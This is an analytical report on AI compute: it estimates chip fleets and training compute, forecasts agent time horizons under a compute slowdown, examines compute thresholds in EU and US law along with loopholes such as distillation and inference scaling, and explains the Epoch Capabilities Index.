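An H100 and its share of the server and other equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so the example cluster needs about 145 megawatts before cooling. Forecasters also estimate chip counts from power, because power is often better documented.

OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. That could power 1.3 million H100s, or about 900,000 GB200s, which would provide as much compute as 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the mix of chips from Nvidia's sales and arrives at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The two methods start from different data, so their close agreement is reassuring.

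A shortage of power could also stop the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's first projection to 2030 for *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) implied an unreasonably high demand for electricity, so it lowered the investment it had assumed. Data center builders have kept up so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

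### How developers divide their compute

Setting aside half the chips for other purposes may be reasonable for a cluster built for training, but it is far too little for a developer's whole fleet. Developers also use chips to answer customers' requests, run experiments, generate synthetic data, and train smaller models and models they never release. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for R&D and about $2 billion on inference. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of the R&D compute spending, or about 7% of the total. Even that share covers several models, including small ones such as GPT-4o mini.

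| Developer | R&D share of compute spending | Final runs' share of R&D compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 70% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | no estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | no estimate |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | about 80% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | about 95% | 12.3% |

The R&D spending figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are the most reliable because both had to publish their accounts when they went public. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic come from press reports, and its 2024 figures for OpenAI are based on investor documents that included a projection for the last quarter. MiniMax's share of final training runs is high largely because of its video models. Without them, it would be about 12%, close to the others.

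Denain and Wu expected companies trailing the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what worked elsewhere. Z.ai doesn't fit that expectation, though MiniMax does. All these shares are shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

The illustrative calculation can be redone for OpenAI in 2025 using these estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025. If growth was steadily exponential, the fleet averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents over the year.

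| Step | Input | FLOP in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| On paper | 900,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit speed for a year | 2.8 × 10^28 |
| Without inference | R&D gets half | 1.4 × 10^28 |
| Without experiments | Final runs get 9.6% of R&D, as in 2024 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Utilisation | 25%, the middle of Denain and Wu's range | 3.4 × 10^26 |

The final figure is about 1/80 of the first, and it covers every model OpenAI finished that year. It is at least plausible, because Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, once the largest known training run, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The weakest input is the 9.6%, which comes from a year when OpenAI was much smaller.

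The calculation estimates how much compute OpenAI used for training, which is less than it could have used. A developer can move chips from experiments to one very large training run, at least for a few months. Epoch AI noted that data centre construction continued while growth in training runs slowed, so developers have more compute in reserve relative to the size of their runs. A low estimate of current training compute is therefore weak evidence of how large a sudden jump could be.

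### National totals

A national chip total has all of these problems. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese buyers legally bought almost two million foreign AI chips. Three quarters of them were H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. Together, the chips are equivalent to about 460,000 H100s.

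ChinaTalk adds roughly 450,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, 900,000 of Chinese-made chips and a million that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The total is 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing needs of China's AI models, was almost the same.

The total counts all four groups of chips equally, although they are not interchangeable. Nvidia won't service large clusters of smuggled chips, and it is unclear whether Huawei's chips perform as specified. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. A reader commented that distance should not prevent training and that Chinese rules on exporting data are the more likely obstacle. The total also does not subtract chips that have burned out.

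Counting only what Chinese companies own gives a much smaller figure. Epoch AI estimates that they owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's total is about 14% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. The two estimates are compatible, but a politician could quote the first to show that export controls work or the second to argue for tightening them.

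A country can't easily train one model on chips scattered across hundreds of sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 3% of ChinaTalk's total for China and 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Horinger also needs nearly twice as much power per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's fleet.

The American total is also misleading, because it includes chips that are not available for training frontier models. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers, all American, probably had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute, but in mid-2025 it used roughly half of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Many of the chips sold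 were not yet running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were in operation, and if it takes six months, 12 million were.

Some published rankings fail much simpler checks. A ranking on the data graphics site Voronoi (2025) lists the United Arab Emirates as having more than 23 million H100-equivalents, which exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of the total sold worldwide. The ranking attributes these to about 188,000 chips, so each chip would have to match more than 120 H100s.

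### What a compute slowdown would do to AI agents

Forecasts of future capability also use the growth rate of chip counts. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* what would happen to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, if that growth slowed. They used the time horizon on software tasks as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

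Their model starts from effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and F is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation, borrowed from the economics of research, describes where better algorithms come from. In the long run,

growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of E

where E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β how much harder new ideas become to find. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, the two equations combine into

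growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ / β) × growth of R&D compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon almost three times as long.

If compute growth halves, the growth of the time horizon therefore halves too. A compute slowdown means smaller training runs and also fewer experiments, which slows algorithmic progress. In Cotra's model, by contrast, algorithms improved at a rate that didn't depend on chips.

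The result requires γ to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it has, because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates. They also tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the groups they compared, and 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model had used its compute. They do not consider this evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families and the line seemed to flatten at the top. They also inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks.

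The same method puts algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, close to the tripling that Cotra's forecast missed. The 95% interval runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so the agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right.

Whitfill and colleagues based their estimates of future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press. These projections stay close to the past trend until about 2028, then grow more slowly. Agents would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2029 on the old trend, but in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the one-month horizon by seven years. It delays a one-week horizon at 50% reliability by two years, or by seven if γ declines as the flattening line suggests.

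A slowdown delays distant milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens in the slow years. Suppose the doubling time lengthens from 7 to 14 months in 2028. A milestone one doubling away at that point would arrive seven months late, and one five doublings away would arrive almost three years late.

The model rules out a software-only singularity, a self-sustaining speed-up in which AI systems improve AI software without more chips. In its second equation, algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, so a million automated researchers would add nothing without more chips to experiment on. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and say the forecast holds only until such a speed-up begins. It is the forecast's most doubtful assumption, given evidence from 2026 that capabilities improved faster without faster growth in compute.

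An appendix relaxes this assumption slightly by adding human researchers, whose number at OpenAI was growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The correction would be larger if labour grew faster, because the appendix gives labour two thirds of the weight in research. If AI agents made the effective research workforce grow fourfold a year while compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold, growth in the time horizon would fall by only about 15% under the same formula.

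The growth of compute in 2026 has not yet tested the forecast, because the slowdown it predicts starts later. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. However, rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, whereas Whitfill and colleagues assumed that a dollar would buy more computation each year. Customers are also using a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in 2025, but R&D's share of its compute fell from about 70% to 50%, so its R&D compute, which is what matters in the model, grew only about threefold.

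Worldwide growth is slower. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic can outpace the industry only by taking a larger share of its chips, and they already had 15% to 20% of the operating total at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, which would give them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Once they can no longer increase their share, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Unless AI has greatly accelerated the economy by then, their compute growth would slow at about the time OpenAI's own projections imply.

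## Legal thresholds based on training compute

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have used training compute to decide which AI models need close attention. These laws rest on a forecast that models trained with more than a certain number of FLOP are more likely to be dangerous than models trained with fewer. The threshold stays fixed while training methods improve, so regulators may spend their time on harmless models above it or miss dangerous ones below it.

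### The lines in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Developers of models between the two thresholds have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and respecting copyright.

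The 10^25 FLOP threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate models below it. Its guidance mentions autonomy and tool use as factors that can decide a model's classification.

These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to its requests about their safety and security measures. It has not named the companies, and the requests do not imply that any of them broke the law, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

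The best-known American compute threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but some state laws use the same threshold. California's governor vetoed one bill that used it, SB 1047, in 2024, but the state enacted another, SB 53, in 2025. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how SB 53 uses compute and revenue to determine which companies must meet its transparency requirements. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26.

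Where to set the threshold is still disputed. In November 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for federal legislation, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his objection that the cutoff is about 100 times below the compute used to train the leading models, roughly 10^27 FLOP, and would burden smaller developers.

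### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend using compute thresholds only to choose which models regulators and developers should examine. The results should then determine which safeguards a model needs. Cloud companies can check a developer's compute figure without learning how the model works. A developer who trains with less compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model.

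*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) makes a similar case and adds that any such law needs a procedure for updating the threshold. The threshold is hard to set because legislators don't know at what level of training compute dangerous skills will jump. In one of the paper's examples, early versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, then improved sharply once training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

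*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the AI developer Cohere, argues the opposite. It points out that better data, better algorithms and further training after the main run can all raise capability without much more compute, and it gives examples of small models beating large ones. Llama 3 8B, for instance, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters. But the laws count operations, and small models often train on more text, so the gap in compute can be smaller than the gap in size. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP (for 15 trillion tokens) and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24 (for 3.5 trillion). Falcon used about five times as much compute and still performed worse, which is a fair point against compute as an indicator, though both models are below the EU's threshold.

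Cohere's second objection is that risk depends on how people use a model. Cohere compares training compute to wattage, which is a poor guide to danger unless one knows whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a loose live wire. Heim and Koessler agree that most AI rules should not depend on compute. They think other rules should cover a hospital's use of a small model, while the compute threshold is for finding general-purpose models that could do large-scale harm.

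As an alternative to compute thresholds, Cohere suggested examining the models that score in the top percentiles on regularly updated benchmarks. Heim and Koessler respond to proposals like this by arguing that a first filter has to work before the model exists, when there are no scores to compare. That is a good reason to use compute for early notice, but a weaker reason to rely on it when a model is about to be released, because by then the developer has test results.

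Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main training run was less successful. They reasoned that later training usually added about 1% to the compute, and the largest addition they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. Those figures are out of date. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the main run when it developed Grok 4, so Heim and Koessler's definition would have missed about half the total. The EU's definition includes later training and the generation of synthetic data.

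### How dangerous models end up below the line

If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has a dangerous skill, other developers may be able to produce the same skill with much less training compute. The table assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in the check on Cotra's forecast. It also uses the savings from distillation and model expansion collected in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), and a trade-off for inference compute from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026).

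| Method | Saving in training compute | FLOP needed to match the 10^25 model |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of algorithmic progress | 27-fold | 4 × 10^23 |
| Distillation from a larger model | 2.5-fold to 10-fold | 1 to 4 × 10^24 |
| Enlarging an existing model | 20% to 76% | 2.4 to 8 × 10^24 |
| About 14 times as many tokens per answer | 10-fold | 10^24 |

Multiplying the rows together would exaggerate the problem, because measured algorithmic progress may already include some of the other methods.

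Algorithmic progress is the largest of these effects and the hardest for a law to keep up with. It is a reason to lower the threshold every year, but Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Regulators may learn that models just above the threshold are harmless, and cheaper computation brings smaller companies within the law's scope. They leave open whether the reasons to lower it or to raise it should prevail.

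Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos recommend assuming that it reduces training compute by up to a factor of ten, but part of their evidence concerns the student's size rather than the compute used to train it. In a more direct comparison that they reproduce, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

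A developer could exploit a legal loophole by training a teacher model above the compute threshold, keeping it in-house and selling only the student model distilled from it. Ord notes that the EU requires oversight of models above its threshold only once they are placed on the EU market. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or setting a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, which would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

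Both remedies require the regulator to know that distillation took place. This was in dispute in July 2026, when American officials accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* noted that it was unknown how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation rather than Moonshot's own ingenuity.

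Model expansion means starting a bigger model from the trained parameters of a smaller one, so that it learns faster than a model trained from scratch. The largest compute saving Pistillo and Villalobos found was 76%, equivalent to about 16 months of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples each year. They expect the EU to add together the compute of both training runs, because the AI Act refers to a "cumulative" amount. That would close part of the loophole, but an expanded model could still perform as well as a model above the threshold while its own total compute stayed below it. They therefore propose a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for expanded models in the EU, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP to be cautious.

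Narrow models can be dangerous with much less compute than any of these thresholds. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Cohere warned that developers could avoid it by keeping the share of biological data low. Revoking the order ended that threshold too, and the EU's presumption applies only to general-purpose models. Lowering the general threshold slightly would not help much, since Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none.

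### Inference compute and the proposed lines at 10^24 and 10^22

Extra inference compute can also compensate for a smaller training run. Ord cites an estimate that ten times the inference compute improves performance as much as three to ten times the training compute. Four such steps, or 10,000 times the inference compute, would be equivalent to between 81 and 10,000 times the training compute. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27, a 1,000-fold difference that is within this range.

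Few businesses could pay that much for every answer, but an attacker may need only one. Somebody trying to break into a single water utility could spend heavily on a few attempts, and Ord makes the same point about information on chemical or biological weapons. The gains usually level off, which limits the danger. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that developers can generally cut training compute by at most about 100-fold if they use 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute. In mathematics and coding, the saving can reach 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Hacking may be closer to coding, because an attacker can often check whether an attempt worked.

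Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument against a much stricter proposal than any existing law. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, has drafted an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and oversight for those above 10^22 FLOP, and ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. If extra inference could make a permitted model as capable as one trained with 10^27 FLOP, the ban would achieve little.

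The analysis combined public benchmark results with estimates of each model's training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 output tokens to reach 70%. Models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Making up for the smaller training run probably takes less than 14 times the inference compute, because models trained with less compute tend to be smaller and so use fewer operations per token.

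Even so, the results support keeping thresholds. Scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period studied, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. This makes Ord's thousandfold jump look unlikely for now, but a tenfold jump is realistic. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would therefore be adequate only if it is safe to allow models that match today's 10^25 FLOP models on some tasks.

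The evidence is thin, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. The benchmarks are mostly scientific and mathematical, and the analysis does not cover running a model repeatedly and keeping the best result, as an attacker probably would. The trade-off also varies by task. OpenAI released two models together, the larger trained with nine times the compute of the smaller. The larger model gained five times as much per extra token on a scientific coding test, but the smaller one gained more on a test of tool use. The number of tokens at which scores level off has generally risen over time.

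Ord is also concerned that developers could use inference to train better models. A model would produce answers slowly and expensively, a new model would learn to give the same answers quickly, and the developer would repeat the cycle. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, and after 40 days it could play at a professional level without searching through possible moves. Nobody has shown publicly that the cycle can go as far with language models. But generating the training data is becoming much cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one set of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year, though the rate depends heavily on how it is calculated.

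A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would also give inspectors a lot of work. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

### How many models will cross the lines

The EU's compute threshold will cover more models every year as training runs grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models it will cover. They projected the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models through 2026, and 30% from 2027. They then divided this share among large and small models in roughly the proportions of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of the training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different inputs.

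| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that covers every new model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, because the threshold rises as the largest training run grows. The 90% intervals for individual years range from 6 to 35 models.

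The forecast's intervals contained all the actual counts from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning had fitted their model to data from the same years. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, is a better test. It has 33 models, plus another 22 that might exceed that threshold. That count of 33 had already reached the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025. Two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP.

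The list is uncertain, since Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. It inferred several of the others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Relying on benchmark scores also defeats part of the purpose of a compute threshold, which is supposed to indicate capability before anyone has tested the model.

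Whether a model's estimated training compute exceeds a legal threshold can depend on the estimation method. An estimate based on benchmark scores puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold. Epoch AI's separate estimate of the chips and training time implies 1.1 to 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation, above the threshold.

The forecast for 2026 is harder to check because Costa's sample has no compute estimate for any closed system released that year. Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 for the leading models is consistent with the forecast of up to five models above 10^27 by the end of the year, but it is a round number from a political argument.

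In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios of 10 and 80. The central figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, though both forecasts rely on the same Epoch AI database. That database omits many less prominent models, so the true number above a threshold could be higher. The EU could have fewer to supervise, because some of the models are not available there.

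### Why old dangers spread while new ones appear at the top

A line tied to the largest run would keep the workload manageable, but it would stop covering new models with a dangerous skill once the frontier had moved far enough ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this matters. They describe a model's performance as

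p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts the money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Large developers benefit from this too, so they tend to reach new capabilities first, while smaller developers are still catching up with earlier ones.

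Suppose a dangerous skill first appears in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, and the compute needed for it then falls threefold a year. Other developers could reproduce it with 10^26 FLOP after about two years and with 10^25 after about four, when they could stay below the EU's threshold. If the threshold were instead a tenth of the largest training run, and the largest run grew fivefold a year, a new model with the skill could fall below it after ten months.

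Both kinds of threshold would cover the first model, however. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They want governments to use that time to prepare, for example by having the most advanced models find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt this would work as well in biology, where attackers may have the advantage.

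How long others take to catch up depends on the large developers, who can lengthen their lead by spending more or by keeping better methods secret. A developer that publishes its model's parameters gives up its lead at once. Others can then run the model without training anything, so a threshold for training compute does not stop them.

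## Benchmark totals and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Once a model exists, a regulator can test it instead of inferring its abilities from compute. But its average score across many benchmarks is a poor indicator of danger, because the average gives full weight to tests so easy that they don't separate the models, tests that repeat one another, and tests with no bearing on the danger in question. Epoch AI publishes an index that largely solves the first problem but not the other two.

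### How an average can reverse two models

Suppose the water regulator has to decide which of two models to inspect first, and has their scores on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 80% | 70% |
| Mathematics | 70% | 60% |
| Network break-ins | 30% | 65% |
| Average of the three | 60% | 65% |
| Average after adding two more science tests | 68% | 67% |

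Model B leads at first. The regulator then adds two more sets of science questions, on which each model scores exactly as it did on the first set. Science now makes up three fifths of the total instead of a third, and break-ins a fifth, so Model A moves ahead even though nobody has learned anything new about either model. Model B is still more than twice as good at break-ins, the one skill the regulator asked about.

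Saturated tests, on which every good model scores close to the maximum, do less damage. If both models score 98% on an easy quiz, adding it to the original three tests cuts model B's lead from five points to less than four. Ten such quizzes would cut it to about one point.

Benchmarks tend to rank AI models in a similar order. Epoch AI compared the rankings from 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a benchmark on a new subject may add little new information. This overlap is the best argument for a single index, since the benchmarks seem to measure something in common.

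Some rankings use hand-chosen weights. In September 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a saturated science test, GPQA Diamond, from its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 then ranked first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For the next version, Artificial Analysis replaced one test and upgraded another, which together carry 15% of the weight, and the two models tied at 53 points. Both orders are valid because the two versions measure different mixtures of skills. The index has no test devoted to hacking. Security is one of seven fields in a test that carries 10% of the weight, so the water regulator would learn very little from the total.

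### Estimating models and tests together

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed estimating the difficulty of each test from the data. Their method resembles item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where m is the model and b the benchmark. C_m is the model's capability and D_b the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope, α_b, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

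Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and kept only models with results on at least four. The fit adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. It can place the benchmarks on a common scale because models were tested on several of them. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second must be harder. A model tested only on hard benchmarks can then be compared with one tested only on easy ones. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

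Only differences between capability and difficulty affect the predictions, which leaves the zero point and the size of a unit arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fixed both with WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by giving it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is

1 / (1 + e^(−1 × (1.60 − 0))) ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, should score 93%, only ten points more than GPT-4, which OpenAI released more than two years earlier. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.4 and a slope of 3, the same equation predicts 8% for GPT-4 and 68% for GPT-5. The method accounts for saturation because large changes in capability hardly change the predicted score when a test is far too easy or too hard for a model, so the result has little influence on the estimate.

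Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

These points are units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the regularly updated version of the method, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of its units equals about 24 index points. The current version also estimates a range of plausible values for each model, as well as the best-fitting one.

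### The trend and the projection to 2028

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When they refitted the model 100 times with benchmarks dropped at random, the median rate was 0.54, so the result did not depend on a few influential benchmarks. Extending the trend for three years gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

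The forecast has been accurate so far. Converted to index points, it passes 161 in June 2026 and reaches about 192 in October 2028. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162.5 in Epoch AI's data, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166. The conversion is rough because Epoch AI has since changed the fitting procedure and the set of benchmarks, and the comparison covers only the first eight months of a three-year forecast.

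Ho and colleagues call their projection naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Slower growth in compute could slow the trend, and AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up. Growth may already have sped up once. When the team allowed one change of slope, the best fit was 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. At the faster rate, three years would add 2.1 units instead of 1.65.

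Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports a similar pattern, with frontier capabilities rising about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. A likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues found that a projection made in September 2024, just before those models appeared, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. But their evidence for an acceleration is weaker than the two rates suggest. They had decided to count only a doubling as an acceleration, and they measured a 1.95-fold change. Their procedure also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

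A capability of 4.4 also has no obvious meaning. To give it one, Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion rule from capability to METR's time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

This gives about three hours for GPT-5. For October 2028 they forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These can't be ordinary working weeks, because putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 weeks at 40 hours each or 11 weeks of work around the clock. The formula explains 85% of the variation among existing models, but none of them is anywhere near 4.4.

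### What one number leaves out

The index corrects for difficulty but does not stop double counting. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. In the regulator's example, if all the tests had the same difficulty and slope, a model's best-fitting capability would be the one whose predicted score equals the plain average of its scores, so two extra science tests would again put model A ahead. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the method to individual questions, which would make arbitrary splits harmless. But two sets of nearly identical questions would still count twice, and for many benchmarks nobody has published question-by-question results.

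Summarizing capability in a single number also involves assuming that a more capable model is better at everything. This is roughly true. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the predictions explained 71% of the variation in scores on average. The exceptions follow a pattern, with Anthropic's Claude models tending to do better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images. In an analysis that Ho and colleagues cite, Epoch AI's Greg Burnham found that the second most important dimension in nearly the same data was what he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

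For dangerous skills, such exceptions matter more than the general pattern. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field. A model trained mainly to break into networks could therefore score low. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so even a general model could get much better at hacking with little effect on its score. Epoch AI built a separate Cyber ECI that adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks.

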